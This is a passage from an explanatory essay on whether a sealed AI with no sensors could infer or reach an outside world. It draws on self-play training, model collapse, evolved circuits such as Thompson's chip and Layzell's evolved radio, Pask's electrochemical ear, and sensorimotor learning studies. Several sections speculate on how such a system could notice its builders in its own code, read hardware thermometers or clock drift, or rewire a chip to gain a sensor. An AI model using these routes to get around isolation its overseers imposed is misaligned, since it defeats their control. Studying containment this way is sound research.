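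A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 this way, although it had practised only on code. Across mathematics and coding together, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model gained 10.2, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, and all the models had already learned from a great deal of human text. The benefit also depended on the starting model, as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points.

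*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was much closer to sealed. It started as two neural networks with random parameters. The generator wrote programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and the learner tried to predict their output one byte at a time. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that pushed the learner further in the direction in which it had recently been improving. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but the generator could have earned that reward just by inserting random bytes.

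The researchers then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction error L fell as the computing power C used for self-play increased, following the formula

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is a floor that the error approaches, A is a constant and α sets how fast the error falls. For most kinds of data, α was comparable to its value for models trained on natural data. Self-play itself made a large difference: a learner given programs sampled at random from the same language improved much more slowly.

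Cowsik and colleagues suggest that practice on abstract programs helps with English because the learner picks up patterns common to many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting. They contrast these with "contingent information", the particular facts and symbols of any one dataset, which self-play cannot supply. The learner could apply the general patterns only because the test showed it the beginning of each passage. A sealed system would never see that beginning, so its practice would help only once someone connected it to a source of data. The experiment itself was not perfectly sealed, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by checking predictions on web text and DNA. This let in only a little information, since no natural data directly changed the networks' parameters.

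Self-play does not automatically keep producing gains. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes long runs that level off or collapse, and cites one explanation in which the part that sets the problems learns to exploit its reward. Once the system has learned all it can from its own data, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. One remedy is to target problems the system can still learn from. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains a generator to do this by rewarding it according to how much a learner's error drops after each batch.

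### When a system's own output makes it worse

Model collapse is a decline in performance over successive generations of a model as their training data contains more and more output from earlier generations. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically appears within a few generations if each receives too little fresh real data. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model loses all information about the original data.

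Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows how this happens. Someone fits a curve to real measurements, draws new samples from it, fits another curve to those samples, and repeats the process. Rare values tend to go missing, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a proof that the spread eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 samples per round and the maximum-likelihood formula, the variance falls on average by 1% per round, to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000.

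The outcome depends heavily on whether the system keeps the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but avoided it when the output accumulated alongside the original data. It also proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit however many rounds of training there are. Other researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse can occur even when the training data mixes real and synthetic material. Avoiding collapse may not be enough, since *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data.

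AlphaZero also learned from its own output, but it improved because the fixed rules of chess determined who had won each game. Similarly, running code in Python can check answers to programming puzzles, and Lean's kernel can check proofs. A system that learns from its own descriptions of the world has no such check, so its errors can build up. A sealed system could therefore keep improving at mathematics for a long time, but it would be wise to preserve whatever its builders had told it about the world and not retrain on its own retellings.

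### Whether it could suspect an outside world

*Extrapolation of everything without sensory input*, a thread on a forum for electric unicycle riders, imagines an AI alone in a void. The AI labels the nothing around it "101", labels that label, and soon has numbers. From these it derives arithmetic and then, the poster suggests, physics. The derivation of arithmetic is reasonable and resembles how mathematicians construct numbers from the empty set. The step to physics fails because mathematics can describe both a universe where gravity weakens with the square of distance and one where it weakens with the cube, and a sealed system would have no observations with which to choose between them.

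A system with no input could still rank possible worlds by simplicity. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a program of length |p| bits a weight of 2^(−|p|). If each program represents a possible world, a world whose program is 10 bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Observations would normally correct a poor initial ranking, and even a few could rule out many worlds. A sealed system has no observations, so it keeps its initial ranking. That ranking also depends on the programming language in which the system measures length, and the effect of that choice shrinks only as data accumulates.

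The system's own code is more informative. Avicenna's man knows nothing of his heart or brain, but a program may be able to read itself, and the data processing inequality does not prevent it from extracting any information about its builders that the code already contains. A routine that waits for a message would suggest that someone once expected to send one. Code for correcting memory errors would suggest that something could disturb the memory. Even the blank networks of Cowsik and colleagues handled data in bytes with 256 possible values, which is an engineering convention rather than a mathematical necessity.

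The system can weigh such clues by comparing how simply each explanation can be described. If it assumes that nothing else exists, it has to accept its entire program as a brute fact, which takes perhaps 8 billion bits to specify. Alternatively, it can suppose that simple laws produced a world, that the world produced builders, and that the builders wrote the program. That explanation requires only enough bits to state the laws and locate the program within the world. If this total is smaller, each bit saved doubles the odds in favour of an outside world under Solomonoff's weighting. The system could not confirm this by simulating a universe until programmers appeared in it, but it could reasonably find the argument persuasive.

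A large, intricate system that can read its own code probably has enough evidence to form the hypothesis that an outside world exists and take it seriously. A short learning program with random parameters has much weaker evidence, because it can be specified in few bits, which makes it easier to accept as a brute fact, and it shows few signs of having been built. Builders who remove more information about the world from a system also leave it less reason to suspect that there is one.

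A system that reached the hypothesis could probably arrive at the idea of perception too. In a simulated world like the Game of Life, a collision can change a pattern, and an observer could later infer the collision from the result. From such cases, the system could work out what a sensor is in general and notice that nothing in its own design appears to be one. It could not work out that light or sound exists unless its builders had left evidence of them. For instance, it could learn a good deal about electricity from a circuit diagram marked with voltages and dimensions, but very little from a few pages of Python. All this evidence would date from before the system started, so it could not show whether the builders were still there.

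## How physical systems have acquired sensors nobody gave them

A system with no input might work out what a sensor is, but it would still have no contact with the world. Real hardware makes such contact quite easily. In a few experiments since the 1950s, devices became sensitive to sound, magnetism or radio waves although nobody had designed them to. They acquired these sensors by trial and error, without reasoning about perception, much as animals did.

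*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) uses a small bone in the mammalian ear to illustrate how sensors arise in nature. In fish, this bone was once part of the gills and later supported the jaw. In early land vertebrates, it was a structural support that also carried vibrations, and it gradually became finer, looser and better at carrying them. When mammals evolved a new jaw joint, two bones from the old joint also became part of the ear. The ear could evolve without foresight because outside vibrations already reached the bone while it served other functions.

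### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an attempt to design a circuit by artificial evolution on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits specified its entire configuration. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

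An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to time waves about 100,000 times longer than the delay of any of its parts, which many people thought was impossible.

The search went as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument recorded the average output voltage.
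3. It scored the circuit by how much the average voltage differed between the two tones. Thompson adjusted the formula so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero.
4. It kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones, favouring high scorers as parents and making an average of 2.7 random changes to each string.
5. It repeated the process with the new strings.

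None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one gave a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations the best circuit was roughly copying its input, and after about 4,100 it worked perfectly. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, and took two to three weeks. An earlier version had failed because its scoring rule depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise a circuit's score.

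Thompson then froze cells one at a time to find out which ones affected the circuit's performance. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output, so they must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The manufacturer had designed the chip for digital logic, but the evolved circuit used the chip's transistors as continuously varying analogue parts.

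The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but when Thompson heated it with a light bulb, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, its output began to flicker at one of the tones. The flicker contained information about the chip's temperature, though nothing used it. Thompson had wired the tones to the circuit's input, so they were not a new sense. His experiment shows that a chip can keep physical sensitivities that its designers tried to suppress, and that a search can exploit them if it tests circuits on the chip itself.

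### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built an "evolvable motherboard" on which evolution could connect individual transistors. It had about 1,500 electronic switches, and a computer could set them all in under a thousandth of a second (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*). Layzell plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. He again left out the capacitors that an engineer would use.

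Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary experiments Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded any strong output, even if it was just noise. The scoring rule was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency, both taken over 20 measurements spanning 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies measured are f_min and f_max, f_target is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. A circuit therefore received a reward of a for any output, and a further reward for a steady frequency close to the target. The 60 Hz limit was meant to stop circuits from earning this further reward with the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

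Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators with a frequency within 1% of the target and an output of at least 100 millivolts. Layzell could not fully explain how they worked. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected did not oscillate.

Some other circuits had scored well without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but had not thought of other signals in the laboratory.

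Picking up radio waves requires an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms kept the current very low. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an electrical earth. An editing error in the 2003 paper made it seem that the researchers had set up the aerial themselves, and the journal later corrected this to say that the circuits had done so.

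Bird and Layzell's explanation is probably right, but it is an inference. The hand test confirms that the input was extremely sensitive, but it doesn't show that the signals came from the PCs, and the paper does not report a test with the PCs switched off. Other circuits on the board certainly depended on their surroundings. One worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. They would start again only if the computer reloaded them by setting the switches in the original order.

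The radio circuit had a sensor in the sense used here, since the voltage on its copper tracks changed with something outside the circuit and the rest of the circuit responded. It had almost no perceptual processing. Bird and Layzell write that the radio determined its own "knowledge of, the world", which seems too generous. The circuit got its score by passing on a strong, fairly steady signal, regardless of what information the signal carried about the PCs.

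### Pask's electrochemical ear

A much older device did have to use the information it picked up. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron sulphate solution with several platinum electrodes in it. When current flowed between the electrodes, thin iron threads grew along its path. The threads conducted better than the liquid, so they drew more current and grew further. Threads that carried no current dissolved. Pask limited the total current, so the more one thread drew, the less was left for the others.

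A person watched an output connected to some of the electrodes and increased the current when the output came closer to what they wanted, which allowed more growth. This reward did not specify what should grow or where. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affected the threads, so any of these could influence which threads survived.

Bird and Layzell report that Pask trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day. He grew another that detected magnetism and a third that responded to differences in acidity. The tone-detecting dish, Pask's ear, is a better example of a new sense than the evolved radio, because Pask rewarded it for telling two sounds apart. The details are less certain. Stafford Beer, who had helped Pask grow an earlier ear in 1956 or 1957, could not later remember exactly how they had rewarded that one.

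### The conditions for a new sensor

Bird and Layzell identify three properties shared by the radio and the ear: both were in the physical world, their parts had no fixed function, and those parts were sensitive to many kinds of influence. A copper track could become an aerial because the search did not restrict it to connecting components.

These properties make a new sensor possible, but selection must also favour it. In both devices, a chance arrangement made the circuit slightly sensitive to something outside it. This improved the score a little, so the arrangement survived, and later changes strengthened the effect. The score has to reward the weak early stages, which is why Thompson's threshold rule failed and why Layzell had to reward noise.

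The score is also the hardest part for a system without sensors to provide for itself. Layzell's computer read the circuit's output through an instrument that converted frequency into voltage. Thompson's computer had a record of which tone it was playing. Pask's dish depended on a person who could already tell the tones apart. In each case, the evolving part began without the new sense, but the whole apparatus could already measure the part's performance. Natural selection avoids this difficulty because an animal's survival is the score and nobody has to read it. A machine working alone would need a result it could read, such as its own speed or error rate, that improved when it used an outside influence.

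### Cariani's classification

The theorist Peter Cariani classified devices by which of their parts can change in response to experience. Cariani (1998) distinguishes four types.

| Type | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Most production-line robots |
| Adaptive coordination | How the device responds to its sensors | A trainable classifier |
| Adaptive sensing and acting | The sensors, or the parts that act on the world | Pask's ear |
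| General adaptivity | All the hardware, including the part that links sensing to action | A line of animals over evolutionary time |

Bird and colleagues use a simpler version of the scheme and compare a device's basic sensations and actions to letters of the alphabet. A machine that learns can combine its existing letters into new words, while building a sensor adds a letter to the alphabet. One of their examples of ordinary learning is a small robot that came to predict from an object's size whether it would be too heavy to lift. The robot had formed a useful new category, but it still had only the sensors its makers had fitted.

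Learning cannot make up for a missing sensor. If two objects produce identical readings on every sensor a machine has, no amount of computation on those readings can tell them apart, but one more sensor might do so at once. The data processing inequality implies the same limit for a sealed system. In *Choosing the Right Observables*, Cariani concludes that designers of trainable machines must foresee what the machines will need to observe. This applies to language models, because training changes how a model responds to text but does not add a sensor, such as a microphone, to the computer.

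Cariani lists four ways to gain a new kind of sensing:

- **Adding a device in front of an existing sense.** A Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks that a person can hear.
- **Acting and observing the result.** A child pokes an object to see whether it moves.
- **Building a new sensor.** The immune system produces many different antibodies and makes more of those that bind to an invader.
- **Bringing the disturbance inside.** Sound shakes the liquid in the inner ear, and cells there detect the movement.

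The Geiger counter and the poke both require working senses, so they can't help a system that has none. Such a system would have to build a new sensor or find a disturbance that already reaches its interior. Cariani uses Pask's dish as an example of both, since vibrations entered the liquid and the threads grew to respond to them.

In 1998 Cariani believed Pask's devices were the only artefacts that had found their own relevant features. Bird and Layzell counted the evolved radio as the second case. Progress in robotics has been slow since then. *Metasensor* (2024) observes that "sensor evolution" in robots often means choosing and arranging sensors from a library the designer has supplied.

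### Whether a simulation can produce a new sensor

Bird and Layzell argue that the radio could not, in practice, have evolved in a simulation. A programmer has to specify how each outside influence changes each sensor, and will leave out influences that seem irrelevant because simulating everything would take too much computing power. Someone simulating Layzell's oscillator, for example, would not have thought to include the PCs on the next desk. Evolution in the simulation can use only the interactions the programmer has included.

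The digital animals in a recent simulation of the evolution of eyes could already see at the start, though very poorly, so the simulation is not a counterexample. In *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), each animal begins with one eye, which has one light-sensitive cell and covers an angle of 45 degrees. It also receives a signal when it touches something. Lund University's press release about the paper, *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision*, instead describes animals that "can't see anything" at the start and develop eyes over many generations.

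The study nested learning inside evolution. Each animal learned by trial and error to use whatever eyes it had, with up to a million steps of practice. An evolutionary algorithm then chose designs for the next generation of 16 animals according to how well the previous ones had performed. The algorithm could change the number and position of the eyes, the number of light-sensitive cells and, in other experiments, the optics or the size of the neural network.

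Animals that had to move quickly through a maze first evolved many single-cell eyes around their bodies. From about generation 15, many changed to fewer eyes with more cells in each. They ended up with seven eyes of four cells each, which together covered 135 degrees. This arrangement resembles the unusual eyes of Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects, more than the compound eyes of most insects. Animals that had to tell food from similar-looking poison evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with a grid of 15 by 15 cells.

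In a further experiment, the researchers kept the food-finding eyes and let only the pupil change. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but very dark. After 30 generations, they also let a transparent element in front of the eye change. Performance fell at first because random shapes scattered the light. By generation 50 the element had become slightly convex, and it later developed into a lens that focused light through a wide pupil.

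The program did not specify these results, and the multi-cell eyes were a surprise. But the program already contained light, cells that detect it, and a transparent element that could bend it. To use Bird and colleagues' comparison, evolution had formed impressive new words from letters the researchers had supplied. An animal in this world could not have evolved hearing, because the world contained no sound. The study therefore supports Bird and Layzell's claim.

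Tiwary and colleagues' measurements also support Cariani's point about missing sensors. Giving the animals larger neural networks improved their performance only if their eyes became sharper too. A longer memory of recent images partly made up for a smaller network, especially when the animals had to follow moving objects.

Bird and Layzell's claim is less convincing if it means that no simulation could ever produce a new sensor. A programmer can specify the laws of a simulated world without listing everything that can happen in it. Gliders, for example, appear in the Game of Life although its rules do not mention them. In a detailed enough simulation of electricity and materials, a piece of metal could become an aerial without the programmer having thought of aerials, just as it can in the real world, where fixed physical laws also limit what can interact. Bird and Layzell call simulating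 the evolution of new sensors "practically impossible", but they also make the stronger claim that only physical systems in the real world can ever construct new sensors as natural evolution does. The 2003 paper leaves open whether pure computation could produce a new sensor.

Circuits evolved in simulation are hard to transfer to real hardware. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, gives the example of a common transistor, the BC109. Simulations usually assume that it amplifies current 350 times, but real ones range from 200 to 800, so a circuit that evolved around the assumed value would probably fail when built. A sealed system faces a more basic limitation, because a sensor inside a simulation detects only the simulated world. The system might learn how sensors can arise but would be no closer to having one.

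### Ordinary computers

An ordinary digital computer meets very few of the conditions under which the radio evolved. Thompson explains that engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how those parts can interact because nobody can calculate the effect of every piece of metal and silicon on every other. Logic gates amplify their signals so strongly that the output quickly settles at 0 or 1, which removes small disturbances. A clock makes the rest of the circuit wait until the output has settled. Most commercial chips work over a range of about ±60°C, according to Layzell, compared with ±5°C for Thompson's evolved circuit.

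A program on such a machine gets the same answer in a warm room as in a cold one. Users want this consistency, but it removes the variation from which a sensor could develop. However often a program rewrites its own code, the processor still carries out each instruction as the manufacturer specified. If every result depends only on the program and its stored data, evolving the code for a billion generations would not produce any information about the room.

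Thompson's chip was also sold as a digital device. The important difference was that his search could reconnect the chip's cells, including into loops without a clock, and measure the result. A self-modifying AI could do something similar if it controlled a reprogrammable chip and could read its output. An AI that can change only its software has far fewer opportunities.

A superintelligence built without sensors may still have some, because real computers are not perfectly predictable from the point of view of a program. Their clocks drift with temperature, and some machines record how many memory errors they have corrected. Many contain thermometers that protect the processor from overheating, and a program that can read one already has a sensor, even if nobody has told it what the numbers mean. In these cases the program would only have to notice that some of the values it can read do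 not follow from its own instructions, rather than evolve a sensor.

### A system that reasons

The evolved radio and Pask's ear show that a device can acquire a sensor without any intelligence. Both had open-ended hardware, and someone else scored them. A superintelligence might lack these advantages, and greater intelligence would not supply them, so the two cases don't show that it could acquire a sensor easily.

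A superintelligence also could not work out by calculation alone which arrangement of parts would work. The successful oscillators depended on small differences between individual transistors that the manufacturer's description does not include, so a system would have to measure its own hardware to find them. Such differences can exist even within a single chip. When Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

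A reasoning system with suitable hardware and a result it could read should need far fewer trials than Thompson's 250,000. It could run an evolutionary search, but it could also form a hypothesis, change one connection and check the prediction. It could look for sensitivities that did not yet improve any score, which evolution preserves only by luck. It could also recognise what it had found, whereas Layzell's circuits amplified radio signals for some time before a person with an oscilloscope realised what they were doing.

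A reasoning system might also miss a sensor that evolution would have used. Engineers usually treat stray signals as faults and try to remove them, and an AI that had learned engineering from them, or that aimed for reliable results, would probably do the same. If it corrected every unexplained variation in its hardware, it would destroy its best evidence of an outside world.

The simplest way to look for such evidence is to repeat the same operation and compare the results. If the program, stored data and starting state are identical, any difference must come from something the program does not determine. A single difference would show very little, because it could be random noise within a component. A variation that affected several separate parts at once, or rose and fell in a regular cycle, would be much harder to explain as noise, and would give the system an unlabelled signal to interpret.

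## Making sense of an unfamiliar signal

A system that finds unexplained variation in its own hardware has a stream of numbers and doesn't know what they measure. How much it can learn from them depends heavily on whether it can change them. If it controls a motor, a heater or a reprogrammable circuit, it can act and see which readings change. If it can only watch, it has to guess what the readings measure and keep the guesses that explain them best.

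### Learning by moving

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, built a program that learned to drive a robot without knowing what any of its inputs or outputs meant. The robot was simulated, in a room of 6 by 4 metres with walls and obstacles. The program received 29 numbers. Of these, 24 came from sensors that measured the distance to the nearest object in different directions, though one of them was broken and always gave 0.2. The other five were the battery voltage and the four parts of a compass. The program could also send out two numbers, which set the speeds of the robot's left and right treads. It learned in five steps:

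1. **Wander.** The program chose a random command, held it for one second and chose another. After five simulated minutes it had 3,000 sets of readings.
2. **Group the sensors.** For each pair of sensors, it calculated how far apart their readings were on average:

   d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

It also compared how often each sensor gave each value, and counted two sensors as similar if they were close on both measures. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot rarely agreed, but a chain of similar neighbours linked them. All 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group, and every other sensor ended up alone.
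3. **Recover the layout.** The program looked for positions for the sensors in the group such that the distance between any two matched d₁. Two dimensions were nearly enough. The sensors formed a ring, with a gap where the broken one should have been.
4. **Learn what the commands do.** With this layout, the program could detect a pattern moving round the ring. It spent 20 minutes trying 32 commands and averaged the motion each produced. Most of the results were combinations of two basic movements, turning on the spot and driving forwards or backwards, and the program identified the command for each.
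5. **Use the movements.** The program then looked for quantities it could control, such as the distance to the nearest wall. By holding one steady while moving, it could follow a path, and it built a map of places from such paths.

The second and third steps work because neighbouring sensors usually detect nearly the same thing. This holds for light as well as distance, and the program also worked on a very different robot, a small camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast. The program arranged the camera's 25 light sensors in a five-by-five grid and found three movements, two sliding and one turning. The learned layout could be a mirror image of the real one, because mirroring doesn't change distances, but it would be just as useful for getting around.

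Pierce and Kuipers made the problem easier. The sensors had no noise, and nothing in the room moved except the robot. They also told the program that sending zeros would change nothing, and gave it tools for finding images and motion, which they did not expect to suit every robot. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later called the result a solution to "a very restricted version" of the problem. Even so, the program found the shape of a sense organ without any information about what the organ detected.

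### Counting the dimensions of space

A system might also try to work out what kind of world the signal comes from, beginning with how many dimensions it has. In 1895 the mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that a mind that knew only its own sensations could get the idea of space from the changes it could cancel by moving. If a ball moves a metre away from you, you can walk a metre after it and recover your original view, but if the ball turns from red to blue, you can't reverse the change by walking.

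Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this into a calculation:

d = p + e − b

- p is the number of independent ways the readings can vary when only the body moves.
- e is the number when only the environment changes.
- b is the number when both change.
- d is the number of independent changes that the body and the environment can each produce, which are the ones the body can cancel.

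The subtraction works because p and e both include the shared changes, while b includes them only once. To estimate each number, a system makes or waits for many small changes, records how the readings shift, and finds the smallest number of basic patterns needed to reproduce all the shifts.

Suppose an eye slides along a rail and can open or close its lid, while a lamp slides along a parallel rail and can change colour. The eye alone can vary the readings in two ways, by sliding and by letting in more or less light, so p = 2. The lamp can also vary them in two ways, by sliding and by changing colour, so e = 2. When both change, the readings depend on three things: the lamp's position along the rail relative to the eye, how open the lid is, and the lamp's colour. So b = 3 and d = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, because the lamp's sliding is the only change the eye can cancel.

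Here d is the number of independent movements, not the number of dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, a rigid object can move in n(n + 1)/2 independent ways, or one on a line, three on a plane and six in ordinary space (three directions of travel and three of rotation). The eye on the rail has d = 1, so its world is a line.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tried a larger case, a simulated rat's head with 40 light-sensitive cells in each of its two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They mixed these 90 readings at random into 300 inputs, and made the algorithm control the head through 300 outputs mixed in the same way. The head had 16 controls, but p came out at 14 because the eyelid and pupil of each eye affect the readings in the same way. Nine light sources could each move in three directions,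 so e was 27, and b was 35. This gave 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for three-dimensional space. The algorithm also found six commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, but could not yet separate translation from rotation.

The scrambling did no harm because the method doesn't need to decode the signal. It depends on whether two readings are the same, and if the scrambling loses no information, a scrambled reading returns to an earlier value only when the original reading does too. A system faced with an unlabelled signal can therefore learn about the space around it before identifying the signal as light, sound or touch.

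However, the count can mislead because it includes every change the body can cancel, even those that are not movements. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for software based on the method gives the example of a light that doubles in brightness, a change an animal can cancel by half-closing its eyes. If the lamp on the rail changed brightness instead of colour, b would fall to 2 and d would rise to 2, which does not fit a space with any whole number of dimensions.

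A body with a limited range of movement causes the opposite problem. In *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018) simulated a head that could turn but not travel, surrounded by three lights that moved over a sphere. The sum was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, which is correct for three kinds of rotation, but a plane also allows three rigid movements. To distinguish rotations from movements in a plane, the system would have to check whether the order of movements matters, since turns about two different axes give different results when their order is reversed, while two slides across a plane do not.

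The calculation also requires tiny movements, because it treats the relation between movement and reading as a straight line. In the same simulation, it was reliable when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree and became less reliable as the movements grew. Real motors and sensors are much too noisy for such tiny movements. A method designed for curved data did worse, finding e in about 40% of trials and never finding p or b. Laflaquière and colleagues blamed the uneven spread of the data and proposed that the agent adjust its movements to even it out.

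### Telling the world from the self

Philipona's rat learned under convenient conditions, because the world never changed while its head was moving. A system on its own would first have to discover that it does not cause every change.

Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, studied this with a simulated agent that had one motor to turn it and one sensor to measure the distance to a wall. While the wall stayed put, each motor position always gave the same reading, so the agent could predict every reading and had no reason to suppose that anything else existed. When the researchers let the wall move among 15 positions, the agent's experience split into 15 patterns. The agent could move freely within a pattern but could not switch from one to another, so it had grounds for treating the switches as external. The method worked only when the wall moved less often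 than the agent did.

Any clues about the outside world in a system's own code date from before it started running, but a change it can neither produce nor predict is evidence that something exists outside it now. A curious system should therefore keep still sometimes, because constant movement makes it harder to notice changes it didn't cause.

A similar approach can find objects. In Laflaquière and Hemion's *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* (2016), the world was a row of 150 cells, each with a value from 1 to 10, and the agent could see three neighbouring cells at a time. An object was a block of 40 cells whose values stayed together when the block moved. At first the agent had no way to separate the object from its background, because the whole scene was equally predictable. After 350 changes of scene, the transitions inside the object still held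 and most of the others had failed, so the object stood out as a cluster. The researchers think that an agent could not form the idea of an object if everything around it kept changing quickly.

Laflaquière (2016), in *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction*, gave an agent a retina of 84 by 84 pixels, divided into 49 patches. He altered the brightness scale of every pixel and shuffled the pixels within each patch. The agent made a million random eye movements over pictures of white squares and recorded which state of one patch tended to follow which state of another. From this it learned where each eye movement sent a feature, and could then pick the movement that brought a chosen feature to the centre of its view. But it had only eight eye movements to learn, and the designer had supplied the division into patches.

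What a system learns about space depends on how it can move. The simulated agent in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) had a retina that could slide but not rotate, so it learned to treat position as spatial and orientation as a property like colour. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) simulated a retina that could also turn, and the agent's internal map combined a plane with a circle that represented orientation. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* also describes an agent that only hears sounds and can shift their pitch. It develops a "space" of pitches, with equivalents of distance and movement, although nothing in its world has a location. A system could therefore use an unfamiliar signal well while being wrong about what it represents.

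All these agents operated in small simulated worlds and had simple goals. Later work examines whether such specialised methods are necessary. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* proposes that an agent should form a map of space as a by-product of learning to predict its next sensory input, provided it explores in the right way. If so, a general learning system would not need instructions to look for space.

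### Brains with a new kind of input

Some animals and people have had to make sense of a new kind of sensory input. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex, which then received signals from the eye. In 2000 they reported that cells in the auditory cortex had come to respond selectively to lines at particular orientations, as cells in the visual cortex do, although the map of orientations was less orderly than in the visual cortex.

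They also tested how the ferrets experienced the signals. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, using lights that the normal side could see. They then showed lights that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they responded to activity in their auditory cortex as something seen. Their sight through this route was less sharp than normal. The experiment suggests that perceptual processing depends heavily on its input, and that a designer may not need a separate method for each sense. However, the cortex already had layers and a way of learning, and fibres that started next to each other in the eye stayed roughly together on the way in.

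Adult humans can also learn to use a new input without surgery. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a television camera to a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points on the back of a dentist's chair. Blind people who sat in the chair learned to recognise objects such as a telephone or a cup from the pattern on their skin. People who controlled the camera themselves came to perceive objects in front of them, while those who could not felt only a tickling on their backs.

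A later device, the vOICe, which Peter Meijer described in 1992, turns pictures into sound. It scans an image of 64 by 64 points from left to right in about a second, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness. In 2012 Ella Striem-Amit and her colleagues reported that some people blind from birth could use it to read an eye chart at better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. At 20/400, a person can make out at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can make out at 400. These people had an easier task than a system with an unlabelled signal, because someone had explained the device to them and they could check what they heard by touch.

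People who gain sight late in life show that having one sense does not automatically enable a person to interpret another. In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by looking if he gained sight. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery had given them sight. Each patient examined a toy-like shape and then picked it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time by touch alone and 92% by sight alone. When they felt the sample and picked it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Those the researchers could retest had improved greatly, one of them after only five days.

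The patients could already tell the shapes apart by sight, so they lacked the link between sight and touch, which they learned quickly from experience. A superintelligence might calculate the link instead, since a corner that feels sharp has a mathematical relation to one that looks sharp. It would still need a second sense or an action to confirm that it had matched them correctly.

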